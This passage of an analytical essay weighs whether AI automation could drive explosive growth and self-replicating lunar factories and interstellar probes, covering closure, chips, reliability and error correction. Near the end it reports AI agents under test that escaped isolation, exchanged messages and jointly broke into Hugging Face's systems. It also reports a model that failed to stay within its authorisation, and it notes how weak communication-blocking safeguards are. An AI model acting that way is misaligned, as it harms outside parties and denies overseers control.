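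Older machines provide the best argument that the remaining problem is control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. People have used remote manipulators since the late 1940s, first to handle radioactive material and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. As Binder argues, this means a machine can do skilled physical work if something competent controls it.

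Demonstrations of robots doing tasks such as folding a shirt don't show whether the robots can do them cheaply, all day, for years. Working on a production line is much harder, and the line's owner needs to know how many parts a robot finishes in an hour, how often it stops production and how soon its hands wear out. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would do six times as much work as a person, which none of these demonstrations comes close to testing.

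### Objections and replies

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, as *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges, citing a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu. Binder replies that Acemoglu's estimate of about 1 per cent of extra US output over a decade essentially depends on AI staying at its 2023 abilities. The reply is fair, but the estimate is still relevant because Acemoglu was forecasting the next ten years, while Binder asks what would happen if AI could do everything. Both could be right if full automation is still decades away.

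Another reason for doubt, which the economist Matt Clancy raises in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, is that several transformative technologies since the first Industrial Revolution have not produced explosive growth. The usual reply is that those technologies still needed workers, who could not be manufactured. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, make this one of their main reasons for thinking that AI could speed up growth about tenfold. After considering nine objections, they conclude that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Clancy also accepts that growth has accelerated before, so the disagreement is mainly about how much weight to give past experience if AI can replace human workers.

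A few tasks might be hard to automate. Binder argues that this would matter less than it seems, since people freed from other work could do them. If one task in 20 still needed humans, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. That is only a little over four doublings, and it assumes that everyone can learn the remaining task and is willing to do it. If the task were repairing chip-making equipment, for instance, the limit would come much sooner. Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by the time workers run out. He may well be right about most of them, but a single task that AI still couldn't do could delay everything that depends on it.

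Companies may also be slow to adopt the technology. In the simple investment model, the wait is about 12 years even if investors commit only a thousandth of national output. Slow adoption would therefore probably delay the growth by years, and would prevent it only if almost nobody invested. A decade's delay could still matter a lot to rivals trying to agree on rules for space.

Supply chains are harder to dismiss, because chip factories take a long time to build and depend on highly specialised suppliers. Binder, commenting as djbinder, doubts chips would be the bottleneck, because they need only a small share of the economy's capital and the industry could make up for long construction times by starting more factories. He admits he hasn't studied the question in detail, and that it could slow growth a lot if AI needs 1,000 times more computing than he assumes. The averages in his tables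 could also easily hide a shortage of one vital machine.

Governments could forbid or restrict automated industry. Binder thinks a complete halt would be very hard to maintain, because any country that allowed it would soon become much richer than those that didn't, and some country would give in. But a country needs chips and machine tools to start an automated economy, and if only a few countries make them, those countries could refuse to sell. Binder mentions that the US government briefly imposed export controls on an AI model, Claude Fable 5, days after its release. Unless the main suppliers cooperate, regulation seems better able to determine which countries grow first than to stop them all.

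### Earth's waste heat

Even if none of these obstacles stopped it, growth on Earth would soon reach a physical limit. Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. Humanity uses about $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts, and Earth absorbs about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight. The number of doublings before the first equals the second is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{1.2 \times 10^{17}}{2 \times 10^{13}}\right) = \log_2(6{,}000) \approx 12.6$$

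Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* calculates that energy use growing tenfold each century would take 400 years to exceed all the sunlight reaching Earth. On Binder's schedule, where the first doubling takes four years, the second two, and each later one about a year, an automated economy's energy use would take about 17 years to match the sunlight Earth absorbs.

People would have to stop well before that. The heat a warm body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If industry adds a fraction $f$ to the sunlight Earth absorbs, the temperature therefore rises by a factor of about $(1+f)^{1/4}$. Starting from today's average surface temperature of about 288 kelvin (15 °C), this gives:

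| Doublings from today | Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 0.8 °C |
| 8 | 4% | 3 °C |
| 10 | 17% | 12 °C |
| 12 | 68% | 40 °C |

These figures leave out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would make the warming worse. Six to eight doublings is therefore a more realistic limit than twelve or thirteen, at least if people are to keep living on Earth. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) also warns that the planet has little margin for extra heat, and argues that waste heat is strictly proportional to the scale and speed of computing. That holds only while the energy used per calculation stays the same. More efficient chips would delay the limit, but each halving of the energy used per calculation would allow only one more doubling of output.

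Solar panels on the ground largely avoid the heat problem, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they are limited by the area available. If Binder's panels covered all the land on Earth, they would supply about 6,000 terawatts, which is 300 times present energy use, or just over eight doublings. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* allows for a 3,000-fold increase from solar power on Earth. That looks too high, since Binder's panels would reach only about 1,000-fold even if they covered the oceans as well. Nuclear power needs far less land but adds new heat, as does power beamed down from orbit.

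Forethought estimates that collectors in space could capture about a billion times more energy than solar power on Earth. But the factories that use that energy would also have to be in space to escape Earth's heat limit.

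## Whether a factory in space can make all its own parts

A car plant on Earth buys its steel, bearings, chips and spare parts from suppliers. A seed factory on the Moon would have to make these itself or wait for a rocket to deliver them. Engineers call the share of its own parts and materials that a factory can make its "closure". Steps 3 and 4 of the argument need very high closure, and a probe at another star would need complete closure because it would have no supplier.

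### What closure covers

Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on a 1980 NASA summer study, divide closure into matter, energy and information. For full closure, the factory has to process every material it is made of, generate its own power and direct its own construction. It could still grow if outsiders supplied some of this. For example, a lunar factory controlled by people on Earth would lack information closure. For matter, Freitas and Zachary also ask whether the factory can make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A factory that produced 99 per cent of its own weight could still stop because it lacked a bearing.

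Closure also depends on what the factory starts from. The study's official report, *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), describes a hypothetical row of robots that are complete except for a fuse. The first robot plugs a fuse into its neighbour, which switches on and does the same for the next. In a sense the robots are copying themselves, but somebody else has built nearly all of each one. The NASA team therefore proposed to measure the difficulty of copying by the length of the shortest program that could do it. For a factory that starts from lunar soil, they estimated this length at no more than about a trillion bits. Only the best memory systems of 1980 could hold that much, but a trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, which now fits on a memory card. Storing the instructions is no longer a problem, but somebody still has to write them.

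The list of parts could also grow without end. A lathe needs bearings, the bearings need a grinding machine, and the grinding machine needs parts of its own. If each part on the list calls for an average of $m$ new ones, the full list is longer than the original by a factor of

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

At $m = 0.5$ the list doubles, at 0.9 it grows tenfold, and at 1 or more it never ends. Industry on Earth makes all its own machines, so some finite list exists. Freitas and Zachary say nobody knows how short that list can be.

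### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

Most of a factory's weight is easy to find on the Moon. The soil contains plenty of iron, aluminium, silicon, magnesium and oxygen, and about half a per cent of it is loose metallic iron that a magnet can pick out. The difficulty lies with elements that a factory needs in small amounts and the soil holds in even smaller ones. Freitas and Zachary calculated how much soil a factory would have to process for each tonne of equipment, assuming that it recovers 93 per cent of each element:

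| What the equipment consists of | Elements | Tonnes of soil per tonne of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of materials that US industry used in the 1970s | 84 | 2,984 |
| A simpler average of the minerals people use, without fuels | 28 | 1,631 |
| NASA's lunar factory | 18 | 45 |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 tonnes of soil would supply more than 90 per cent of the mass, and the rest of the soil would be dug for the remainder.

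According to *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to NASA's report, a factory that produced all 84 elements would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. Producing only 18 could make copying up to a thousand times faster. But the shorter list contains no copper, so the wiring would have to be aluminium, and iron is the only magnetic material on it. The factory would also need boron for its chips, and the team knew of no boron ore on the Moon. They hoped to get fluorine and chlorine from minerals that occur there only in traces. The appendix checks that the factory could make each substance from others on the list, but it does not show that there would be enough of each.

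A rough comparison suggests that the chemical plant in NASA's design is too small. *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) cites earlier work in which a lunar plant could process at least 40 times its own mass in a year. At that rate, a plant supplying 100 tonnes of equipment a year would weigh about 110 tonnes if each tonne of equipment took 45 tonnes of soil. That is more than the entire seed, and NASA's design has only two acid-leaching plants of 1.25 tonnes each. The gap may be smaller, since 40 is a minimum and much of the soil might only need sorting. At 14 tonnes of soil per tonne of equipment, the plant would weigh 35 tonnes.

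Some parts are hard to make even where every element is plentiful. Freitas and Zachary list microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments among the "vitamin parts" that a factory might import because they are light and difficult to manufacture. A machine that grinds accurate bearings needs accurate bearings. Oils and greases need carbon and hydrogen, which are scarce in most lunar soil. In 1980 the NASA team planned to bake them out of the soil along with other trapped gases, which make up about a thousandth of its weight. Spacecraft have since found ice near the lunar poles that contains carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen. That makes plastics, rubber and lubricants much easier to produce, but only within reach of the ice.

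### What a small import share adds up to

Studies around 1980 concluded that factories in space could make 90 to 96 per cent of their products' mass from local material, though those factories were not meant to copy themselves. If a share $q$ of each new tonne has to come from Earth, a factory that grows from mass $M_0$ to mass $M$ imports

$$q\,(M - M_0)$$

At 96 per cent closure, $q$ is 0.04, and growing from 100 tonnes to a million tonnes takes about 40,000 tonnes of imports. The last column below shows a billionfold increase from the same 100-tonne seed.

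| Closure | Imports to reach 1 million tonnes | Imports to reach 100 billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300,000 tonnes | 30 billion tonnes |
| 96% | 40,000 tonnes | 4 billion tonnes |
| 99% | 10,000 tonnes | 1 billion tonnes |
| 99.99% | 100 tonnes | 10 million tonnes |

Rockets carried very roughly 2,000 to 3,000 tonnes a year to Earth orbit in the mid-2020s. Landing a tonne on the Moon takes about four tonnes in low orbit, according to *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016). Landing the 40,000 tonnes would therefore take 160,000 tonnes in orbit, or 50 to 80 years of launches at the mid-2020s rate. Even at $1,500 a kilogram, the low end of what Metzger and colleagues expected from the Falcon Heavy rocket, launches to low orbit alone would cost $240 billion.

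That would be much less of an obstacle during an industrial explosion. If launch capacity doubled every year along with the rest of Earth's industry, it would reach a total of 160,000 tonnes in about six years. But the lunar factory could then grow only as fast as the supply of rockets. Once waste heat stopped industrial growth on Earth, shipments would probably level off too, and the factory would grow by a fixed amount each year instead of doubling. At 96 per cent closure, every tonne landed adds 25 tonnes of factory, but level shipments could not sustain the thirty doublings that a large solar swarm requires.

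The factory would still need imports after it stopped growing, because parts wear out. If a factory of mass $M$ imports a share $q$ of its parts by mass, replaces a share $d$ of itself each year and grows at a rate $g$, its yearly imports are $q(g + d)M$. A million-tonne factory at 96 per cent closure, with parts that last ten years, would need to import 4,000 tonnes a year just to stay the same size.

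### How designers have tried to close the gap

NASA's 1980 design starts with 100 tonnes of equipment on the Moon. Robots melt the soil into paving slabs to make a round platform 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells. Other robots dig a ring-shaped pit around it and bring the soil to chemical plants, which supply metal, glass and silicon to workshops. The workshops make parts, which robots assemble to extend the factory. After a year of unpacking, the factory is supposed to make 100 tonnes of its own components each year, including every kind of part it needs.

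Freitas and Zachary say the one-year copying time was a trial value, which the team chose before estimating what equipment such a factory would need. The 100-tonne mass was partly a compromise between earlier estimates, which ran from 15 to 107 tonnes for lunar factories that copied only part of themselves and up to 433 tonnes for an interstellar one. The power estimates also vary widely, from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. A roof over that platform would receive about 15 megawatts of sunlight with the Sun overhead and none during the two-week lunar night, so ordinary solar cells could not supply the upper estimate.

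Their growth projections therefore assume a one-year copying time without justifying it. If each seed spends a year building its own replica, annual output reaches about 50,000 tonnes after ten years, including the year of unpacking. If every new machine starts contributing to production as soon as it is ready, annual output reaches about a million tonnes in the same period. The gap reflects the same difference between payback time and doubling time that affected the estimates for industry on Earth.

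The 433-tonne figure comes from the interstellar replicator that Freitas published earlier in 1980. His seed was to land on a moon of a giant planet in another system and grow for about 500 years into an industry that could build and fuel new probes. Since no supplies could follow it, he gave the seed the same mix of 84 elements as US industry. Building a copy from lunar soil would take about 1.3 million tonnes of raw material, nearly 300 times as much as NASA's factory would need. A long schedule is much more believable for such a machine than a single year. It would hardly delay the settlement of a galaxy, though it would add centuries to every stop.

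Another scheme from 1980 was much faster. In the *Solar Power Satellite Program Review*, a workshop group describes a 37-ton lunar installation that could make a second chemical plant, machine shop and electromagnetic launcher in 90 days. In that time its chemical plant would produce 11 tons of metal and 12 tons of silicon, plus oxygen. That is too little solid material for the installation to copy itself completely in 90 days.

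Metzger and colleagues, who worked at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, take a different approach. Their first equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and can't copy itself. It makes a second set from poor alloys, which is cruder and two and a half times as heavy as Earth-made equipment, and each set then builds a better one:

| Generation | Weight compared with Earth-made equipment | Share of its electronics made on the Moon |
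|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 2.5 | almost none |
| 3 | 1.5 | 90% |
| 4 | 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 1 | 99% |
| 6 | 1 | 100% |

With two years per generation, the total mass landed from Earth would be only 12 to 41 tonnes. Landing 12 tonnes would lead to 156 tonnes of industry with 60 robots, and landing 41 tonnes would lead to 40,000 tonnes with up to 100,000 robots. Importing parts only while the factory is small is the best answer so far to the import problem, because the imports stop before they become expensive. This approach also makes sense for a probe, which could in principle carry all the imported parts from the start.

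The schedule is much less convincing. It assumes that each 3D printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, while commercial machines at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds a generation could take up to ten years, and the whole plan half a century. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most parts instead, which seems reasonable. Sunlight matters even more, because if the machines had power for 40 per cent of the time instead of 70, the final industry would be less than a tenth of the size. The plan leaves out the cost of developing the equipment and paying people on Earth to operate it until it can run itself. The percentages for electronics are targets set in advance, so the model doesn't show how the factory would meet them.

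The smallest design would not make all its own parts. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, propose a spacecraft of under 100 kilograms that would mine asteroids and print its own mechanical parts from metal powder in a binder. It would carry chips, sensors, solar cells and wiring from Earth for each planned copy. They estimate that it could reproduce about 70 per cent of its mass, but do not say how long copying would take. They thought one could launch by 2030.

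Each copy would save only two kilograms, because it would need 23 kilograms of parts from Earth and an ordinary probe without the mining and printing equipment would weigh 25. The first self-replicating probe would be 45 kilograms heavier than an ordinary one, so on those masses it takes about 22 copies to break even. Borgue and Hein give 17, falling to 4 if the probe could reproduce 90 per cent of itself. Their design would be a useful test of asteroid mining, but we could learn little from it about growth, since the probes stop multiplying when the stock of parts runs out.

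Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, wants to close the remaining gap by making motors and electronics out of local material. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), he reports that his group has 3D-printed electric motors and identified a way to print circuits for neural networks from a similar range of materials. Motors matter because nearly every machine in a factory has them, from excavators to printers. He also argues that newer methods would simplify Freitas's factory, since a printer can do some of the work of both a parts workshop and an assembly line. He suggests a copying time of a few years at most.

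### The chip problem

To make a chip, a plant first purifies silicon until no more than about one atom in a billion is foreign. It grows the silicon into a crystal, slices it, coats the slice with a light-sensitive film and projects a pattern onto it. Chemicals then eat away the exposed parts, and traces of phosphorus or boron change how the silicon conducts. The plant repeats these steps dozens of times, lining up each pattern with the ones below, and a speck of dust can ruin the chip.

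NASA's appendix includes the chemicals for this, among them silane, hydrofluoric acid, nitric acid and freon. All consist of elements on its list of 18, but some of the methods are poor. The standard ways of making nitric acid need platinum or existing nitrate deposits, so the lunar factory would pass nitrogen and oxygen through an electric spark, which converts at best 2.5 per cent of the gas. Hydrofluoric acid attacks ordinary pipes and tanks. The team also left silicon purification largely unexamined.

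The machines are a bigger obstacle than the chemicals. The most advanced lithography machines, which project the patterns, weigh roughly 150 tonnes each, 1.5 times the mass of NASA's whole seed. Their lenses or mirrors, lasers and motion controls come from many specialised suppliers, each with its own parts list. A lunar factory wouldn't need the most advanced kind, but even a simple chip plant needs clean buildings. Metzger and colleagues set aside 80 tonnes of construction equipment to build dust-free laboratories, ten times the mass of their first landing.

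One way round this is to import the chips. Electronics make up about 390 kilograms, or 5 per cent, of the 7.7 tonnes in Metzger and colleagues' first set of equipment. If later equipment needs the same share and lunar factories make 99 per cent of the electronics, imports fall to 0.05 per cent of the total mass. A million-tonne factory would then need only 500 tonnes from Earth. During the first decade or so of growth, shipping chips would be far easier than building a plant to make them. Importing becomes impractical once the factory reaches 100 billion tonnes, because it would then need 50 million tonnes from Earth. Relying on imports also gives chip makers on Earth, and their governments, a way to stop the factory from growing.

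The alternative is to use cruder electronics. Metzger and colleagues expect the first lunar chips to have far fewer transistors than those from Earth, and think they would be good enough for machines designed around them. That is probably right for running a motor or a furnace, but less so for anything that needs a lot of memory. Freitas and Zachary estimated that a complete description of NASA's seed would take 272 billion bits. Storing it would take 17 million memory chips of about 1980, which held some 16,000 bits each. At a gram apiece, they would weigh 17 tonnes, a sixth of the seed's mass. Tape or discs would be lighter, but crude processors have the same problem, and an AI that can run a factory without people needs far more computing than the NASA team allowed for.

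The most practical approach seems to be for the factory to make simple chips for its motors and sensors and import a few advanced ones for planning and control. That would work well on the Moon for a long time. A probe sent to another star would have to carry enough advanced chips to last until it could make its own.

### What people have built

Machines that copy themselves from ready-made parts have existed since the late 1950s, when the geneticist Lionel Penrose built simple blocks that joined into copies of a starting pattern. Later groups made robots that assemble other robots from prefabricated modules. These machines are close to the robots that lack only a fuse, because most of the difficulty is in making the parts, which people supply. The RepRap, a desktop 3D printer from 2008, goes a little further by printing many of its own plastic parts, but somebody has to buy the motors, electronics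 and metal rods and put it together.

NASA's report sets out a series of milestones. A machine should first copy itself from finished parts, then do so while also making something useful, then copy itself from prepared materials such as metal stock, and only then from raw soil. People have reached the first milestone with simple machines, and have achieved parts of the third.

Work with material from other worlds is at an even earlier stage. Metzger and colleagues describe field tests in Hawaii in 2008 and 2010 of equipment for extracting oxygen from soil. A plastic printer has operated on the International Space Station since 2016, and a European machine printed metal there in 2024, but both used material from Earth. On Mars, NASA's MOXIE experiment made 122 grams of oxygen from the atmosphere between 2021 and 2023. The OSIRIS-REx spacecraft brought back about 120 grams of material from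 an asteroid in 2023. None of these projects turned rock into a machine part in space. A 100-tonne factory that copied itself in a year would have to process about 12 tonnes of soil a day.

This record makes Ellery's claim that self-replicating probes are imminent hard to accept. A printed motor is an advance, but a factory also has to refine the metal, make the insulation and bearings, build the printer and assemble everything. For circuits, he had only identified a method, which is far from having a working computer. The NASA team limited itself to technology that seemed conceivable within a twenty-year research programme, and more than forty years later nobody has built even a small version of its factory. This is weak evidence about feasibility, since no government paid for the programme, but it does show that a design on paper is a poor guide to timing.

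Ellery, like Tipler, wants to show that nobody else is out there, so timing matters less to him than it does here. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) places the technology within about a century of the invention of radio. An error of two hundred years would not affect an argument about the history of the galaxy, but it would matter enormously to rivals on Earth racing to launch first.

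Full automation would change the outlook more than any existing hardware. Borgue and Hein name AI, 3D printing and asteroid mining as the three technologies holding back complete self-copying, and a large supply of AI engineers would presumably speed up progress on the other two. They could search for factory designs with fewer elements and fewer kinds of part, and test them on Earth in sealed halls stocked with imitation lunar soil. The design studies identify no physical law that would stop them. But none of the studies gives a copying time based on working equipment, so the one-year figure for a factory in space is much less certain than the one for industry on Earth.

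## Running factories in space without people

Engineers on Earth could answer a question from a lunar factory within three seconds. The wait grows with distance, since no signal can travel faster than light:

| Location of the factory | Time for a question and its answer |
|---|---|
| The Moon | 2.4 to 2.7 seconds |
| Mercury | 9 to 25 minutes |
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 26 to 66 minutes |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 8.5 years |

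People on Earth can steer machines on the Moon directly, as Soviet operators did with the rover Lunokhod 1 in 1970, but this becomes difficult with many machines. If one person could watch ten robots, the 100,000 robots in Metzger and colleagues' largest lunar industry would need 10,000 people on duty at any moment. AI would remove the need for so many operators. It could run in data centres on Earth, so the lunar factory would need fewer advanced chips.

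If a robot arm slipped on Mercury, it would cause damage long before a command from Earth could arrive, so machines there would have to control themselves. People on Earth could still decide what the machines built. At another star, the machines would have to do everything themselves: find ore, adjust their methods when the ore isn't as expected, trace faults, make repairs, and redesign parts that can't be made from local materials.

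*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) treats this redesign as the main AI problem for a self-replicating probe. Sintering, which fuses grains by heating them, works on many kinds of soil, while each pure metal needs its own process. A probe that relied on sintering could settle in more places, but its parts might be weaker and the rest of the design would have to allow for that.

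### What spacecraft do alone today

Spacecraft already handle some difficult tasks without commands from Earth. In 2020 OSIRIS-REx guided itself to a brief touchdown on the asteroid Bennu by matching camera images to a stored map, while its signals took 18.5 minutes to reach Earth. DART steered itself for the last four hours before it hit the asteroid Dimorphos in 2022. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma et al., 2023) reports that the rover's self-driving system checked the ground for 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres it covered in its first Martian year. The nearest thing to unattended repair is Orbital Express, a 2007 test in which one satellite refuelled another and fitted a new battery, with varying amounts of human supervision.

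In each case people had defined the task and built the equipment for it. Hein and Baxter point out that today's probes essentially wait for orders when something new happens. Even a simple tool can need a lot of help. The InSight lander carried one that was supposed to hammer itself up to five metres into Mars, but the soil clumped instead of closing around it, so the tool bounced in place. Engineers tried to rescue it for almost two years before giving up in January 2021. A new factory would have many tools working in unfamiliar soil at once.

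Borgue and Hein judged in 2020 that AI could not yet manage a large replication plant. This is one reason their probe is so small and leaves some navigation to people on Earth.

### How reliable the machines must be

A population of replicators grows only if each one makes more than one working copy before it fails. Suppose a replicator makes copies one after another, each taking a time $T$. A share $p$ of the copies work, and failures strike at random after an average working life $L$. The population then grows at a rate

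$$g = \frac{\ln(1+p)}{T} - \frac{1}{L}$$

With a copying time of one year and four working copies out of five, this gives:

| Average working life | Working copies per machine | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.6 | doubles every 1.4 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 | doubles every 1.8 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 | doubles every 7.9 years |
| 1 year | 0.5 | halves every 1.7 years |

Ellery correctly writes that expansion continues as long as replicators multiply faster than they fail, but in a race they also need to multiply quickly. Machines that last two years would take 237 years to complete thirty doublings, compared with 43 years for machines that last ten. Replicators that take longer to copy themselves must also last longer. If a copy took 500 years, as in Freitas's interstellar design, a replicator would need to last about 850 years on average for the population to grow. No machine part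 lasts that long in use, so the factory would have to keep replacing its own parts.

Living things meet the same condition by producing many offspring, most of which die. Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026) argues that a probe can't copy this strategy because it has to build a particular object to exact tolerances within decades.

Making even one copy takes a great many steps. If each step has a chance $\varepsilon$ of going wrong, the chance that $n$ steps in a row all succeed is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This is how many steps a factory could take before that chance falls to the level shown:

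| Chance of error per step | 90% chance of no error | 50% chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 steps | 69 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,050 steps | 6,900 steps |
| 1 in a million | 105,000 steps | 693,000 steps |

If inspection catches 99 out of 100 errors in time to redo the step, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 falls to 1 in a million. But a factory can remake a bad bracket more easily than a cracked furnace. The inspector also needs to have different blind spots from the worker, and two copies of the same AI would probably have the same ones.

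### Errors in the stored instructions

Each new factory of NASA's 1980 design would need its own copy of the 272 billion bits that describe it. Ellery and Eiben report in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* that spacecraft communications typically get one bit in a million wrong and can routinely achieve an error rate of one in a billion. Each copy would contain about 272,000 wrong bits at the first rate and 272 at the second. At the rate they recommend, one in a quadrillion ($10^{15}$), only about one copy in 3,700 would contain a wrong bit.

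Error-correcting codes make such rates possible by storing extra bits that reveal mistakes. The simplest code stores every bit three times and takes the majority. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. A Hamming code needs fewer extra bits. It adds three check bits to every four bits of data, which is enough to correct any single error among the seven. Engineers can nest one code inside another for greater accuracy. Ellery and Eiben note that the resources needed grow only linearly as the error rate falls exponentially.

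Codes can't restore a memory that has been destroyed, so a factory also needs backups. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, consider copies that each face a fixed risk of loss in every period. Any fixed number of copies will eventually be lost, but the information has some chance of lasting forever if the number grows with the logarithm of time. This growth is slow, since it means adding the same number of copies each time the archive's age increases tenfold. The result assumes that the copies fail independently, so they should not all be in one factory.

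Researchers disagree about whether replicators would still drift from their design. Ellery argues that codes, together with a cap on the number of generations, would prevent it. In an earlier paper, he and Eiben wrote that divergence in a growing population appears inevitable and that codes may only slow evolution. Even at one error per quadrillion bits, about 270,000 of a billion copies of NASA's instructions would contain a new mistake.

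Built-in checks could catch most of these copying errors. Freitas and Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that von Neumann's design could survive some mutations because he wanted to know how machines might evolve to become more complex. Probe builders don't need their machines to evolve, so they could make the instructions so brittle that any change prevents further copying. Accidental errors therefore look manageable.

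Deliberate changes are harder to control. Ellery and Eiben propose freezing each machine's neural network after training and letting machines receive messages but not send them. They admit that even their simple circuits would need some adjustment, because no two are exactly alike. A probe that must redesign itself for unfamiliar ore would need far more freedom. An error-correcting code would preserve a bad redesign as well as a good one.

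If some replicators did drift, they might start to feed on the others. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (Chen, Ni and Ong, 2022) describes how one mutation could damage both a probe's ability to recognise its own kind and the way it gathers material. The original population could then rise and fall in cycles instead of growing exponentially. But *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) reports that large numbers of the original probes persisted when predators spread through a simulated network of stars. Wiley's explanation is that predators start later and must also stop to copy themselves, so they can't catch an expanding front in every direction. If probes drift, the sender is therefore more likely to lose control of some of them than to have them all destroyed.

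### Wear and faulty hardware

A machine can also produce bad copies from perfect instructions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes C. Phoenix on "physical mutation", in which a badly made robot arm builds arms that are likely to have the same fault.

*Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) argues that such faults would eventually stop any wave of probes. It compares probes to ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. If ribosomes are accurate enough, their error rate settles at a stable level, but otherwise each generation makes more errors than the last until the system collapses.

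In his model, each copy works 95 per cent as well as its parent. Copying takes longer as quality falls and stops when it reaches 10 per cent of the original, so the line dies out after 45 generations. With stars five light-years apart and probes travelling at 0.01c, the first 100 light-years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take another 114,000. The probes never get beyond 225 light-years, a distance that perfect copies would cover in 45,000 years.

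Kowald's model assumes the decline it illustrates, as he more or less concedes by calling it a toy. He accepts that an accurate enough probe would avoid the problem, but his main argument is that nobody would build one, because extra accuracy slows copying and people who live for a century or two have little interest in stars their probes will reach after thousands of years. This argument is weak when applied to anyone who wants to claim the galaxy, since they would have good reason to accept slower copying in exchange for lasting accuracy.

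There is also a good engineering reply, which is that machines can check their work against something other than the machines that built them. Ellery relies on precision measurement and calibration to keep quality steady. On Earth, machine tools have even become more accurate over two centuries, although older tools built the newer ones. Workers can make flat surfaces by rubbing three rough plates against one another in turn, with no flat plate to start from. A probe could likewise measure length with a laser instead of a metal ruler that wears.

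Still, a factory without these checks would degrade noticeably long before it reached another star. If every machine copies itself once per round, then after thirty rounds the average machine is fifteen copies removed from the original. At a 5 per cent loss per copy, it would work less than half as well as the original.

### What tests of AI show

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it, and most of the tasks involve software. In November 2025 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the figure to 5 hours 20 minutes, and a correction in March 2026 cut recent models' results by up to a fifth.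 By May 2026 METR had measured at least 16 hours for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Horizons have grown very quickly, but they are much shorter at higher reliability. The original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was only 27 minutes for tasks it could complete 80 per cent of the time. If its risk of failure had been the same for each minute of work, the estimate would have been about 93 minutes. The lower result suggests that the model also failed at some quite short tasks. A factory would often need far better than 80 per cent reliability, and even with a constant risk of failure, a 16-hour horizon would shrink to 14 minutes at 99 per cent.

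Software tasks are also weak evidence of how well a model could run a factory. A program gives the same result each time it runs, many of its errors trigger automatic messages, and it can be restored from a saved version. In a factory, furnaces wear out, sensors drift, and a mistake may not show until a part breaks months later. A 16-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, and a model may finish it much faster, so the figure doesn't mean that the model could run a plant for 16 hours. The tests are relevant to planning, programming machines and tracing faults, which are a large part of running a factory.

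Ellery doubts that language models suit the physical world at all, because they don't learn through senses and movement. He prefers systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Recent work in which language models direct robot arms makes so broad a doubt less convincing, but it doesn't show that the models could keep a smelter running.

A capable AI might also do things nobody asked it to do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relays a report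 that the company later dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These agents were working on hacking tasks, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often a factory controller would exceed its orders. But it is a reason to doubt safeguards that depend on keeping machines from communicating, such as Ellery and Eiben's. OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they had done. If a probe at Proxima Centauri had a similar problem, its sender would learn of it more than four years later, and an order to stop would take just as long to arrive.

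### What AI an interstellar probe needs

Hein and Baxter sort interstellar probes into four types by what their AI has to do:

| Type | What it does |
|---|---|
| Explorer | Carries out a planned mission in a system already studied from afar, and makes spare parts from stored designs |
| Philosopher | Forms and tests its own scientific ideas, and uses local material on a small scale |
| Founder | Builds on a large scale, such as a habitat for people |
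| Ambassador | Talks to any aliens it meets |

They place self-replication under the Philosopher, but their list of tasks gives finding resources, designing, processing, building and testing only to the Founder, and a replicating probe needs to do all five. They think specialised AI could in principle do most of the work on these missions, though some, such as a Founder's, might need broader abilities. Complex systems behave in unexpected ways, so a probe that builds more has to improvise more.

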